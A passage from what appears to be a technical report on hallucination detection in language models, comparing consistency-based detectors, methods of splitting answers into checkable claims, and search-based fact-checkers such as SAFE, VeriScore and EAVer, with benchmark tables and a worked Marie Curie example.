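Other kinds of check also did worse, though the drop was smaller. For Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the science questions, the score of a classifier trained on hidden activations from the other dataset fell from 0.91 to 0.73. Within the Qwen and Llama families, varying errors became much rarer as model size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common, so repetition catches a smaller share of the mistakes as models get larger.

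Ding's main experiment found the same weakness in a stronger model. In a graduate course, 53 participants each put a set of questions to models of the gpt-4.1 family, drawing 50 samples per question. On GPQA, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the results, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Samples from gpt-4.1-mini agreed less often, and the model was slightly more accurate. A smaller test of Claude models showed a similar pattern. Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of these, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.6. These were hard multiple-choice questions, so the error rates don't carry over to biographies, but they show that a model's samples can mostly agree and still often be wrong.

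Reasoning seems to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged, and computed the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. For example, if a model gives five wrong answers, of which three are identical and the other two are unique, three of the ten possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.3. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, turning reasoning on raised the chance of a match from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. The chance rose for both model sizes on all five benchmarks. Reasoning also made errors less common, with the share of problems on which the model was right less than half the time falling from 37% to 14% on average. The study covered only mathematics and multiple choice, so it does not show whether reasoning has the same effects on factual prose.

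Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness". In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models that applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to mistakes confirmed by clinicians, even after adjusting for benchmark performance.

Asking a second model helps somewhat. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Ding found much more overlap between gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose the same wrong option on ten of the 15 questions they both got wrong, about twice as many as chance would predict. The figures are compatible because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had just three wrong options. Together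 they suggest that a second model will often disagree with a repeated error, but that agreement between two models is not independent confirmation.

### Comparisons from 2026

In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detection methods under one set of rules on 17 datasets, ranging from trivia to program code. They used four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and drew five samples per question. GPT-4o-mini labelled each whole answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference. The table shows the average AUROC on question answering for some of the methods.

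| Method | Access | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Black-box | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | Black-box | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Semantic entropy, with token probabilities | Grey-box | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Perplexity (average token improbability) | Grey-box | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
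| Trained classifier on activations | White-box | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

SelfCheckGPT did better than stated confidence on the Llama models, but the two performed almost equally well on the Qwen models. Across all tasks, stated confidence averaged 0.58 on Llama-3.2-3B, while three methods based on repeated answers averaged 0.68 to 0.69. Perplexity, which requires only one answer, beat both on question answering, so someone with access to token probabilities may not need repeated samples.

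Semantic entropy scored far below the 0.79 its developers reported. The test used half as many samples, different models and a broader mix of questions, including multiple choice, so the lower score doesn't refute the earlier result. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, warn that scores from different benchmarks are directly comparable only if the data, labels, units and metrics are similar enough. They also describe consistency as "only an indirect proxy for factual support".

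In *From Tokens to Semantics* (September 2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY tried to fill the gaps by combining signals. They used seven datasets and four models, usually with ten samples per question. For many wrongly answered questions, the samples were all grouped as having the same meaning, which gives an entropy of zero. The share of wrongly answered questions where this happened ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts.

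On GPT-5.4, basic semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.62. TopK, a score that uses token probabilities, did better on all seven datasets, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.81. Because the API returned only one candidate per token, TopK measured only how much the model's average token log-probability varied across the ten answers.

The grouping probably causes part of the failure. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped answers whose lists were similar enough. Two long summaries that differ in one figure will usually end up in the same group. A text-only variant that kept the degrees of similarity instead of sorting answers into groups scored 0.750 on GPT-5.4's financial summaries, compared with 0.492 for the basic method. But the variant was unreliable, scoring only 0.468 on the same task with GPT-4.1-mini.

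They also trained a classifier, called Stacked, on both the meaning-based and the token-based signals. It came first or tied for first in 11 of the 26 combinations of model and dataset, and was within 0.05 of the best method in 20. But each dataset had at most 200 questions, and on every dataset the best method's margin of error overlapped with that of at least one other method. Stacked also needs labelled examples from the target task. Stacked and TopK both need token probabilities, which makes them grey-box in this report's terms, although the study calls its methods black-box. Neither can be used with GPT-6 Astra, whose API withholds those probabilities.

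### Fixed sampling settings

The experiments above mostly set the temperature, which controls how much the answers vary. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, while SelfCheckGPT and OpenHalDet used 1. The flagship APIs of late 2026 don't let users set it. If their default produces little variation, more of the samples will fall into one group and score zero, and drawing more samples may not help much.

Raising the temperature would not always help. When Pawar and colleagues tried several settings, Stacked did best on the ambiguous questions at 0.5, with an AUROC of 0.700, and fell to 0.461 at 1.2. On questions that required combining several facts, its AUROC rose from 0.634 at 0.5 to 0.706 at 1.2. A cut-off chosen at one temperature may also be wrong at another, which is the larger problem. A rule such as "search any claim that scores above 0.3" therefore needs retesting, on answers already known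 to be right or wrong, whenever the model or its default temperature changes.

Rewording the question is another way to get varied answers, and no API setting prevents it. Ganesh and Shokri found over 50% inconsistency across different prompts on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a medical test. Some of that variation may come from the wording rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge, so consistency scores from reworded prompts aren't interchangeable with scores from repeating the same prompt.

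### Choosing which claims to search first

Disagreement between samples is still a useful warning. If samples give three different years for the same event, at least two must be wrong, and a checker with a limited number of searches has good reason to check that date first. A service can also decline to answer questions on which the samples disagree. Farquhar and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on the remaining questions.

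Agreement can also save money by showing when to stop sampling. In a simulation by Ding, a rule that stopped once the answers had converged used about 20 samples per question instead of 50, with no increase in errors. However, the majority answer was still wrong about 60% of the time, so agreement did not make the answers trustworthy.

For the same reason, a checker shouldn't skip a claim just because the model repeats it. Claims that could do harm if false, such as a drug dose or a filing deadline, need a search however stable they are. It also makes sense to search a few stable claims at random to estimate how often such claims are wrong. In the Curie example, a checker who could run only one search and used it on the claim with the most disagreement would confirm that she joined the Academy of Medicine, but leave the false claim about her election in the answer.

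## Splitting an answer into checkable claims

An evidence-based check starts by splitting the answer into short claims. A program cuts the answer into sentences and sends each one to a language model, usually with the user's question, a few neighbouring sentences and an instruction to list the claims in that sentence. This model, the splitter, can be the same one that wrote the answer.

*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) prints its full instruction for splitting an answer into claims. It tells the model to write each claim as one simple declarative sentence, keep every name, date and number, add nothing, and avoid duplicates. The model must also split compound sentences at words such as "and" and "because", and keep reporting verbs so that an announced plan isn't reported as an event. For example, it should split a sentence about Albert Einstein's publication of special relativity and his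 Nobel Prize into one claim about each.

### Atomic facts

Many current splitters build on *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which defines an atomic fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. A whole sentence was too large a unit because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in the paper's data mixed supported and unsupported information.

Min and colleagues asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI (a chatbot that searches the web) for biographies of 183 people, then had InstructGPT split each sentence into facts. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 facts, or 4.4 per sentence. Human annotators corrected the lists. They split facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, where they judged the model's splits too fine. For the automatic version of the method, Min and colleagues used the uncorrected facts, which they considered close enough to the human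 ones.

### Verifiable claims

Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist mostly of specific, objective statements, which also made them an easy test. Other answers contain advice, opinions, analogies and hypothetical examples. If a splitter turns these into claims too, the answer gets a lower score when, for example, there is no evidence for an analogy.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) instructs its splitter to extract only verifiable claims, which it defines as describing a single event or state with the details, such as time and place, that identify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is one verifiable claim, but an atomic splitter would separate the founding, the year and the place. The splitter in *VERISCORE* also receives up to three sentences before the target sentence and one after it, so that it can replace pronouns. FActScore's splitter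 left pronouns in claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game."

The number of checkable claims varies widely with the kind of text. VeriScore's splitter found 2.08 per sentence in biographies, 1.71 in explanations for laypeople, 0.92 in replies to prompts that ChatGPT users had shared, and 0.03 in short stories. A test on biographies alone can't show whether a splitter correctly returns nothing when a sentence has no checkable claims. Song and colleagues also found that a model's score on one kind of text did not necessarily predict its score on another.

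Three annotators compared VeriScore's claims with those of SAFE, a 2024 method that extends FActScore's instruction and adds context in a separate step. They preferred SAFE's list in 26 of 360 judgements. The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE, because the annotators had to pick the list with the least uncheckable content, and Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's final step, which filters out irrelevant claims.

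### The Curie answer in full

A fine-grained split of the Curie answer gives five claims:

1. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
2. Marie Curie was born in 1867.
3. Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics.
4. Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
5. Marie Curie was elected to the French Academy of Sciences in 1911.

The sentence about her courage is left out because it can't be checked. In the others, the splitter has replaced "she" with her name and "that year" with 1911, so that each claim can be searched for on its own. Each replacement is a small inference. The sentence before "that year" mentions both 1903 and 1911, and a splitter that picked 1903 would send the checker a claim that wasn't in the answer.

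Only claim 5 is false, but the score depends on how the splitter cuts the true ones.

| How the splitter cuts the answer | True claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One claim per checkable sentence | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Birth sentence whole, prizes separate | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Birthplace and birth year separate as well | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| The same, plus three trivial truths such as "Warsaw is a city" | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |

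If one of n claims is false, the score is (n − 1)/n, which approaches 1 as the splitter divides the true material into more claims, even though the answer hasn't changed. Scores of 0.80 and 0.75 from different splitters are therefore no evidence that one answer is more accurate than the other.

### How splitting goes wrong

Missing context is obvious in a claim such as "She was elected that year", but a claim that looks complete can also lack context. Suppose a splitter divides claim 5 into "Marie Curie was elected to the French Academy of Sciences" and "The election took place in 1911". A search would confirm the second claim because the vote she lost was in 1911, so the score would rise to 5 out of 6.

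Splitting adds invented content when it produces a claim that the original sentence doesn't imply. Tran and colleagues give an example in which FActScore's instruction turned what people "said they thought" into a plain statement of what they believed. In another, the splitter dropped the number from "1,000 years". A checker may judge the altered claim correctly but still misjudge the original answer.

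Missed claims are harder to notice because they don't appear in the results. If the splitter skipped the election, the Curie answer would score 4 out of 4, and a reader would find the omission only by comparing the claims with the original text.

Trivial claims inflate the score. The annotators in Song and colleagues' study complained of claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "Longwood House is a place". One sentence in Min and colleagues' data credits the singer Ylona Garcia with appearing in three television shows, but Wikipedia supports only one of these appearances. The splitter broke this sentence into eight facts, including that each show is a television show. Annotators marked four as supported, two as unsupported and two as irrelevant. FActScore includes irrelevant facts in the denominator, so the sentence scores 4 out of 8, whereas counting only the three appearances would give 1 out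 of 3.

A statement can also mislead when each of its parts is true. Take the invented sentence "Marie Curie lost the Academy's vote in January 1911, so the Nobel committee gave her the chemistry prize." Both halves are true, but she won the prize for discovering radium and polonium. Tran and colleagues explicitly instruct the splitter to divide "A so B" into A and B, which removes the causal link, the only false part. Song and colleagues found a similar problem with a sentence about Andrew Johnson's impeachment and the precedent it set for later impeachments. No splitter can break that sentence into atomic claims without losing its point.

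### Measuring the faults

In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) measured several of these faults separately. They used GPT-4o throughout and ran four splitters on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot.

A claim counted as invented if the original sentence and its context did not imply it. The check for missed and uncheckable content split every sentence into small elements, labelled each as checkable or not, and recorded which ones the claims covered.

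To test whether a claim has lost important context, a model writes a second version with all the context restored, and the program searches for evidence on both. Missing context counts as a fault if the two verdicts differ, or if the evidence for the short version doesn't support the full one. For example, a sentence calling Stephen Miller the architect of an immigration policy might be shortened to "Miller has been described as an architect", which a page about a building architect named John Miller might support.

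| Splitter | Claims the source implies | Checkable elements covered | Uncheckable elements kept out | Claims with no harmful loss of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| DnDScore | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |

VeriScore's claims contained little uncheckable material, but they omitted 44% of the checkable elements, so the check would miss any errors there. DnDScore and SAFE covered far more of the checkable material but also included most of the uncheckable material. All four methods lost context in about one claim in five.

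Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's method, first removes uncheckable sentences or parts of sentences. It then looks for ambiguity in what a word refers to or in the grammar, and discards the whole sentence if readers given the context would probably disagree about its meaning. Finally, it splits what remains into claims and puts any context it has inferred in square brackets, so that readers can see what it added. Discarding ambiguous sentences avoids checking the wrong claim, but it can also let false statements go unchecked.

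GPT-4o split one set of answers into claims and did most of the grading. In a spot check of 80 claims, its judgement of whether the source implied the claim differed from the researchers' in only five cases.

The figures for DnDScore need more caution. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze published this method in 2025 to study how splitting and restoring context affect each other. Metropolitansky and Larson rebuilt it from a description and ran both steps in a single prompt, but *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) describes it as splitting first and then restoring context in a separate step, to identify people and things clearly while adding as little as possible. The published version might therefore do better or worse than the table suggests.

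### Repairing the claims

Tran and colleagues' system, CREDENCE, checks a finished list of claims with simple rules. A grammar parser looks for claims that contain more than one assertion, other rules check that every name, date and number from the source appears in the list, and a similarity score catches near-duplicates. The program fixes what it can by splitting claims, restoring missing details or deleting duplicates. If problems remain, it prompts the language model for one more attempt.

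On 100 social-media-style sentences, rule-based repair cut the share of claims with more than one assertion from 8.7% to 4.0% for the model Qwen3-8B, and the full process cut it to 2.2%. But Tran and colleagues had built those sentences using the same conjunctions that the repair rules look for. On 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, the rules alone left the share at 6.6%, and the full process reduced it only to 5.3%. In about 4% of cases on the social-media set, the second attempt also joined claims that the first had correctly separated.

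The splitter can also be trained. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) starts from Llama-3.1-8B and a four-step instruction: find the checkable part of the sentence, rewrite it to stand alone, identify relationships such as cause or sequence, then write the claims. The third step is meant to preserve links like the "so" in the Nobel example.

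They first trained the model on about 13,700 splits written by a much larger Llama model. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward that combined correct formatting, another model's grades on a checklist of claim quality, and how closely the checker's verdicts on the claims matched the known label for the sentence.

The table shows averages over six test settings. Macro-F1 measures accuracy, giving equal weight to supported and unsupported text, with a maximum of 100.

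| Splitter | Claims per input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's instruction | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| VeriScore's instruction | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| Four-step instruction, no training | 7.8 | 69.2 |
| Four-step instruction, trained model | 8.1 | 71.8 |
| Four-step instruction, 405-billion-parameter model | 8.7 | 71.1 |

Training thus let a small model match one about 50 times its size, although the small model was not the best splitter in every setting. When Magomere and colleagues skipped the training examples and dropped the checklist, rewarding only formatting and the checker's verdicts, the model learned to make fewer, coarser claims. This raised its score from 67.5 to 72.7 on biographies like those it had trained on, but lowered it from 68.6 to 64.9 on general-knowledge answers.

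### How fine the cut should be

Two methods from August 2026 take nearly opposite approaches to how finely an answer should be split. TriQua, by Liu and colleagues, is meant to score details separately without losing their context. It stores each fact as a core of subject, relation and object, and attaches details such as the date as qualifiers. It searches using the whole fact, but scores the core and each qualifier separately. If an answer said Curie was born "in Warsaw in 1868", VeriScore would mark one claim wrong and give no points, while TriQua would give one point out of two and identify the year as the error.

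On 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore. TriQua's difference rose to 0.092 when Liu and colleagues scored each fact as a single unit. TriQua had the smallest error with all five models they tried, but the test favours methods that count small units because the human scores are also shares of atomic facts.

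They also tested the claims from 200 longer answers on various subjects. According to a judge model, the source implied 98.5% of TriQua's claims and 97.0% of VeriScore's. More of VeriScore's claims could be understood on their own (98.0% against 95.4%), but sometimes because the splitter had added context that the source didn't contain.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, keep the sentence as the basic unit and break it down only when its structure is complicated. A model lists the sentence's entities, such as people, places and dates, and links those that the sentence directly connects. If the links form one connected network, and no two entities are more than three links apart, the checker judges the whole sentence at once. Otherwise it judges each link separately, with the full sentence as context, and writes new claims only for links that the evidence doesn't settle. The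 checker would probably judge the Curie sentence about two Nobel Prizes as a whole, since each prize links directly to her.

With GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck needed about 21 searches per answer, compared with 34 for VeriScore and 94 for SAFE. Wang and colleagues compared accuracy on 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck, VeriScore and a third method had all covered. ElementCheck averaged 57% correct across three labels (supported, contradicted and unsettled), and VeriScore averaged 52%. With only two labels, supported and not supported, both scored about 74%. This test, too, suits ElementCheck, because the correct labels belong to whole sentences and the program had to match VeriScore's claims back to them.

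Splitting an answer too coarsely can also cause errors. Magomere and colleagues tested DyDecomp, an earlier system that decides whether to split an input at all, and it produced only 1.7 claims per input. Among long Copilot answers, it recognised 94% of the supported ones but only 8% of the unsupported ones. A search can confirm much of a long answer that contains one false detail, so the detail is easily overlooked.

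The evidence on whether to split short claims at all is contradictory. Tran and colleagues found that splitting raised the accuracy of a trained 8-billion-parameter checker from 54% to 80% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. Liu and colleagues also used claims from SciFact, with a 397-billion-parameter model as the checker, and got a slightly higher F1 score without splitting (89.0) than with splitting by TriQua (87.2). Across their full collection of short claims, scores were also higher without splitting, at 86.2 against 85.9 with that model and 87.6 against 83.5 with a smaller one.

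The strength of the checker may explain much of the difference. Splitting can help a weak checker notice one false part of a dense sentence, but a checker strong enough to judge the whole sentence gains little from it. Splitting also makes a system stricter, because one wrongly rejected piece fails the whole claim. The experiments differed in other ways, though. Liu and colleagues supplied the evidence with each claim and had only 89 SciFact claims. Tran and colleagues had to search for evidence, and they give two conflicting accounts of how they combined the verdicts on the pieces.

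No single way of splitting answers suits every checker, so anyone who changes the checker should retest the splitter on answers with known errors. Anyone who publishes a score should also name the splitter and report the number of claims.

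## Searching for evidence on each claim

After a program splits an answer into claims, it has to search for evidence on each one. A search engine returns pages that match the words of the query, but these pages may not settle whether the claim is true. The quality of the evidence therefore depends on the query and on how much of each page the program reads.

### One claim, five searches

Many later systems build on SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes its procedure. A language model writes a query for one claim, and a paid service called Serper runs it on Google and returns snippets, the short extracts that appear under each link. The model reads the snippets and uses them to write the next query. After five rounds, it reasons over all the results and decides whether they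 support the claim.

Here is how three rounds might go for the claim that Marie Curie was elected to the French Academy of Sciences in 1911. The queries and the choice of snippets are invented, but the facts in them are real.

| Round | Query | What the snippets mention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marie Curie elected French Academy of Sciences 1911 | Her 1911 Nobel Prize; Pierre Curie's entry into the Academy in 1905; her entry into the Academy of Medicine in 1922 |
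| 2 | Marie Curie candidate Academy of Sciences vote result | She stood for a vacant seat in 1911 and lost by two votes |
| 3 | Édouard Branly Academy of Sciences 1911 votes | Branly won the second round by 30 votes to 28 |

The first query repeats the claim and returns only irrelevant snippets, none of which mentions her election to this academy in 1911. The second searches for the result of the vote without assuming who won, and finds the answer. The third searches for the winner and confirms it. SAFE would still run two more searches, because it always makes five. It would then label the claim "not supported", as it also does when the evidence doesn't settle a claim.

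False claims make poor search queries. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article about tests of six models with web search in February 2026, notes that a mistaken name in a question makes it hard for a model to answer correctly. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of checking whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. The search may return pages that mention both 1921, the year the prize was for, and 1922, the year he received it, so the checker can easily confuse them.

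### How often SAFE agrees with people

Fan and colleagues scored SAFE and two other automatic judges against the consensus labels of two postgraduate students. The students independently labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, deciding for each claim whether the reference was correct and whether the cited work supported the content. This took them about ten hours because they had to understand the cited papers first.

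| Comparison | Agreement on the reference | Agreement on the content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE with the consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| Fan and colleagues' own judge, with the consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |

SAFE was almost as good as the others at checking references but worse at checking content. It trailed the best judge on content by about seven claims in 120, all from one kind of question. Research papers are also hard for SAFE, which works best on facts found in an encyclopedia.

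Agreement rates don't show whether a judge accepts too many claims or too few, and they depend on how common unsupported claims are. If four in five claims lacked support, a judge that rejected every claim would agree with the students 80% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues tested SAFE, running on GPT-4.1, on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers with human labels for each claim. SAFE accepted 65.6% of the claims that people had labelled unsupported. The exact figure should be treated with some caution, because the comparison covered only claims that SAFE worded closely enough to the human version, and SAFE is a rival to the team's own method. But the result suggests that SAFE can easily accept a false claim even after five searches.

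### Encyclopedias, snippets and whole pages

A fixed copy of an encyclopedia is cheap to search and gives the same results every time. *FactAlign (2024)*, a paper on training models to give more accurate long answers, replaced SAFE's Google searches with a Wikipedia search to save money. The resulting counts of supported and unsupported claims per answer correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82, respectively.

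The paper concludes that the change made very little difference. However, similar totals don't show that the two versions agreed on individual claims, since each could reject five claims without rejecting the same five. The questions also covered only 38 topics. The encyclopedia may have no entry for an obscure person or a local event, and a checker that treats missing evidence as a failure will then reject true claims.

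Google covers far more, but Serper returns only snippets and some details about each page. Fan and colleagues warn that the evidence may be in a table, a footnote or a later section that the snippet leaves out. SAFE can then reject a true claim, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. Suppose a page reads "Many expected to see Curie elected to the Academy of Sciences in 1911, but Branly won." The snippet "Curie elected to the Academy of Sciences in 1911" would appear to confirm the false claim that she was elected.

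Reading whole pages avoids this problem. *FaStFact* (Wan and Tan, 2025) collects the full text of web pages because earlier systems often had too little evidence. A page can be too long to give to the checker in full, so a program usually selects the relevant parts. Wang and colleagues' variant of *FaStFact* downloads the top five pages, cuts them into chunks and keeps the five chunks that best match the query's words. This selection can still discard the crucial passage. For example, a paragraph about Branly's victory might not contain the word "elected" or Curie's first name.

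When the answer is a summary, the user's document can also serve as evidence. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet (2026)* checks each claim in a summary against both the document and web pages. This prevents a checker from rejecting a claim just because the web doesn't mention it. But a false claim can then pass if the document supports it, so the score mixes truthfulness with faithfulness to the document.

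### Checking the pages an answer cites

A checker can also start from the answer's own citations. HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, tests this in three-turn conversations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each reply, another language model, acting as the user, asks a follow-up question. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

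For the three subjects other than programming, the judge works claim by claim:

1. It extracts claims that come with a citation.
2. It searches for the cited source and other evidence, in up to five rounds. After each round, a model decides whether the evidence is sufficient or writes a better query.
3. It downloads selected sources, typically up to two web pages and one PDF per round, and keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
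4. It decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. If it can't decide, it passes the claim to a model that can search the web by itself.

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either part of the last step. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but said the questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would miss this error.

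Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge reads each one as a whole. The judge fails an answer that installs or imports nonexistent software or calls a nonexistent function.

The table shows the percentage of failed claims (failed answers for programming) for two of the strongest models at the time of the benchmark's release in February 2026.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search |
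|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Web search halved the average for Opus 4.5, but with search Opus did slightly worse on programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases.

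Search helped more with finding real sources than with reporting them accurately. On the research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's rate of bad references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the rate of claims that the source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues think this is partly because the models couldn't open PDFs directly from search results, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs.

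Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply appeared again later in the conversation, depending on the model and subject. Failure rates rose as the conversation went on, except in programming.

These percentages are not rates of false statements, because a true claim fails if the model attaches the wrong paper to it, and a false claim passes if the cited page contains the same mistake. The check would catch the false sentence in the Curie answer if the answer cited the American Institute of Physics page on her lost vote, but not if it cited a blog post that wrongly said she won. The judge also skips claims without a citation, so its results don't show whether the rest of an answer is true.

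### What it costs to search every claim

According to Zheng and colleagues, SAFE can need 13 calls for a single claim: two model calls to make the claim self-contained and check its relevance, five to write queries, five searches, and one model call for the verdict. At that rate, an answer with 50 claims needs 400 model calls and 250 searches.

The searches are cheap. Fan and colleagues paid about $0.11 for the searches to judge ten answers with roughly 120 claims. At that price, 250 searches would cost between $0.05 and $0.23, assuming each claim took one to five searches. The rest of their bill went to the model that reads the results. Overall, their judge cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model with web search and took about as long.

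Time can be a bigger obstacle than money. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that VeriScore, which makes only one search per claim, takes about 100 seconds to check a typical answer. That answer has 14 sentences and 23 claims, so VeriScore needs 14 calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 calls to judge the claims, or 60 in all. At that pace, SAFE's 650 calls would take about 18 minutes, although checking several claims at once can shorten the wait. Such delays matter most to developers who want to score thousands of answers while training a model.

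### Searching once per sentence

VeriFastScore, the faster method that Rajendhran and colleagues propose, searches for each sentence instead of each claim. In the example above, this reduces the number of searches from 23 to 14. It then gives all the snippets, about 186 per answer, to a small trained model along with the full answer. The model lists the claims and judges each one in a single call.

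The whole process was 6.6 times faster than VeriScore. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 when averaged for each model.

Agreement on individual claims was weaker. VeriFastScore reached the same verdict as VeriScore on 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different verdict on about 18% and missed 15%. VeriFastScore may therefore be good enough for comparing models but less suitable for checking whether a single sentence is true. VeriScore also makes mistakes, so some of the disagreements may be its errors.

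Searching before splitting also means the queries lack context. The sentence "That year she was also elected to the French Academy of Sciences" doesn't contain Curie's name or the year, so as a query it could return pages about any woman elected to the Academy. The answer's other sentences would return pages about Curie, but those pages may not mention the vote.

### Skipping claims that seem certain

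EAVer, by Zheng and colleagues, reduces the number of searches by having the checker group claims about the same person, thing or event and rate its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low. If every claim in a group is rated high, the checker judges them without searching. Otherwise it searches for evidence on the whole group, writes a short note on what it found and uses that note for all the claims in the group.

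They trained small models to follow this procedure on 1,447 worked demonstrations. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the demonstrations using the correct verdicts, which the small models did not have when tested. The table compares the version based on Qwen3-8B with other methods on the human-labelled FaStFact-Bench. The search counts are averages over this benchmark and a second one built from VeriFastScore's data.

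| Method | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| FIRE, which searches until it can decide each claim | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48.1% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, no special training or search | 0 | 54.3 | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |

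EAVer had the highest macro-F1 and used about 80% fewer searches than VeriFastScore, but it accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Without any searches, Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than every method except EAVer, so much of the difference between methods may come from the strength of the checker and its training.

EAVer never searches for evidence on a false claim if the checker is confident about it and about everything else in the same group. All five claims in the Curie answer are about her, so if the checker rated them all highly, it would accept her election without looking it up. If the answer also mentioned the Academy of Medicine and the checker was unsure about that, it would search, but probably for "Marie Curie Academy of Medicine", which would turn up the lost vote only by luck.

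On the VeriFastScore data, EAVer's verdicts were correct for 85.1% of high-confidence claims, 67.3% of medium-confidence claims, and 80.4% of low-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues suggest that low-confidence claims often contain rare names or technical terms, which make searches precise.

A version that didn't use confidence to decide when to search made 7.7 searches per answer on FaStFact-Bench, instead of 4.1. It accepted almost the same share of unsupported claims (36.1% against 35.9%) and had a slightly lower macro-F1, so skipping searches did little harm on average in this test.

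FaStFact also skips searches for claims it is confident about, but its threshold is stricter. In the version that *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* describes, the checker labels a claim without searching only if its confidence exceeds 0.995. The remaining claims go to the stage that downloads full pages. If the confidence were well calibrated, at most one in 200 of the labels assigned without a search would be wrong. Ding's experiments found large gaps between confidence and accuracy, which is a reason to test the calibration on known answers first.

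### When the evidence is missing or misleading

A search can't settle every claim. Reports of a new event may not exist yet, or may be out of date within hours. A local rule may appear only on a council's website, perhaps in a language the checker handles poorly. The relevant part of a specialist article may be behind a paywall, leaving only the abstract. In these cases the correct verdict is "not settled", but a checker with only two labels must label the claim supported or unsupported.

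Answers about specialist subjects are also the ones that most need checking. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about little-known artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models were more likely to decline to answer about the invented items, and tended to guess about the real but obscure ones. They may have learned just enough about the real items to produce a plausible answer.

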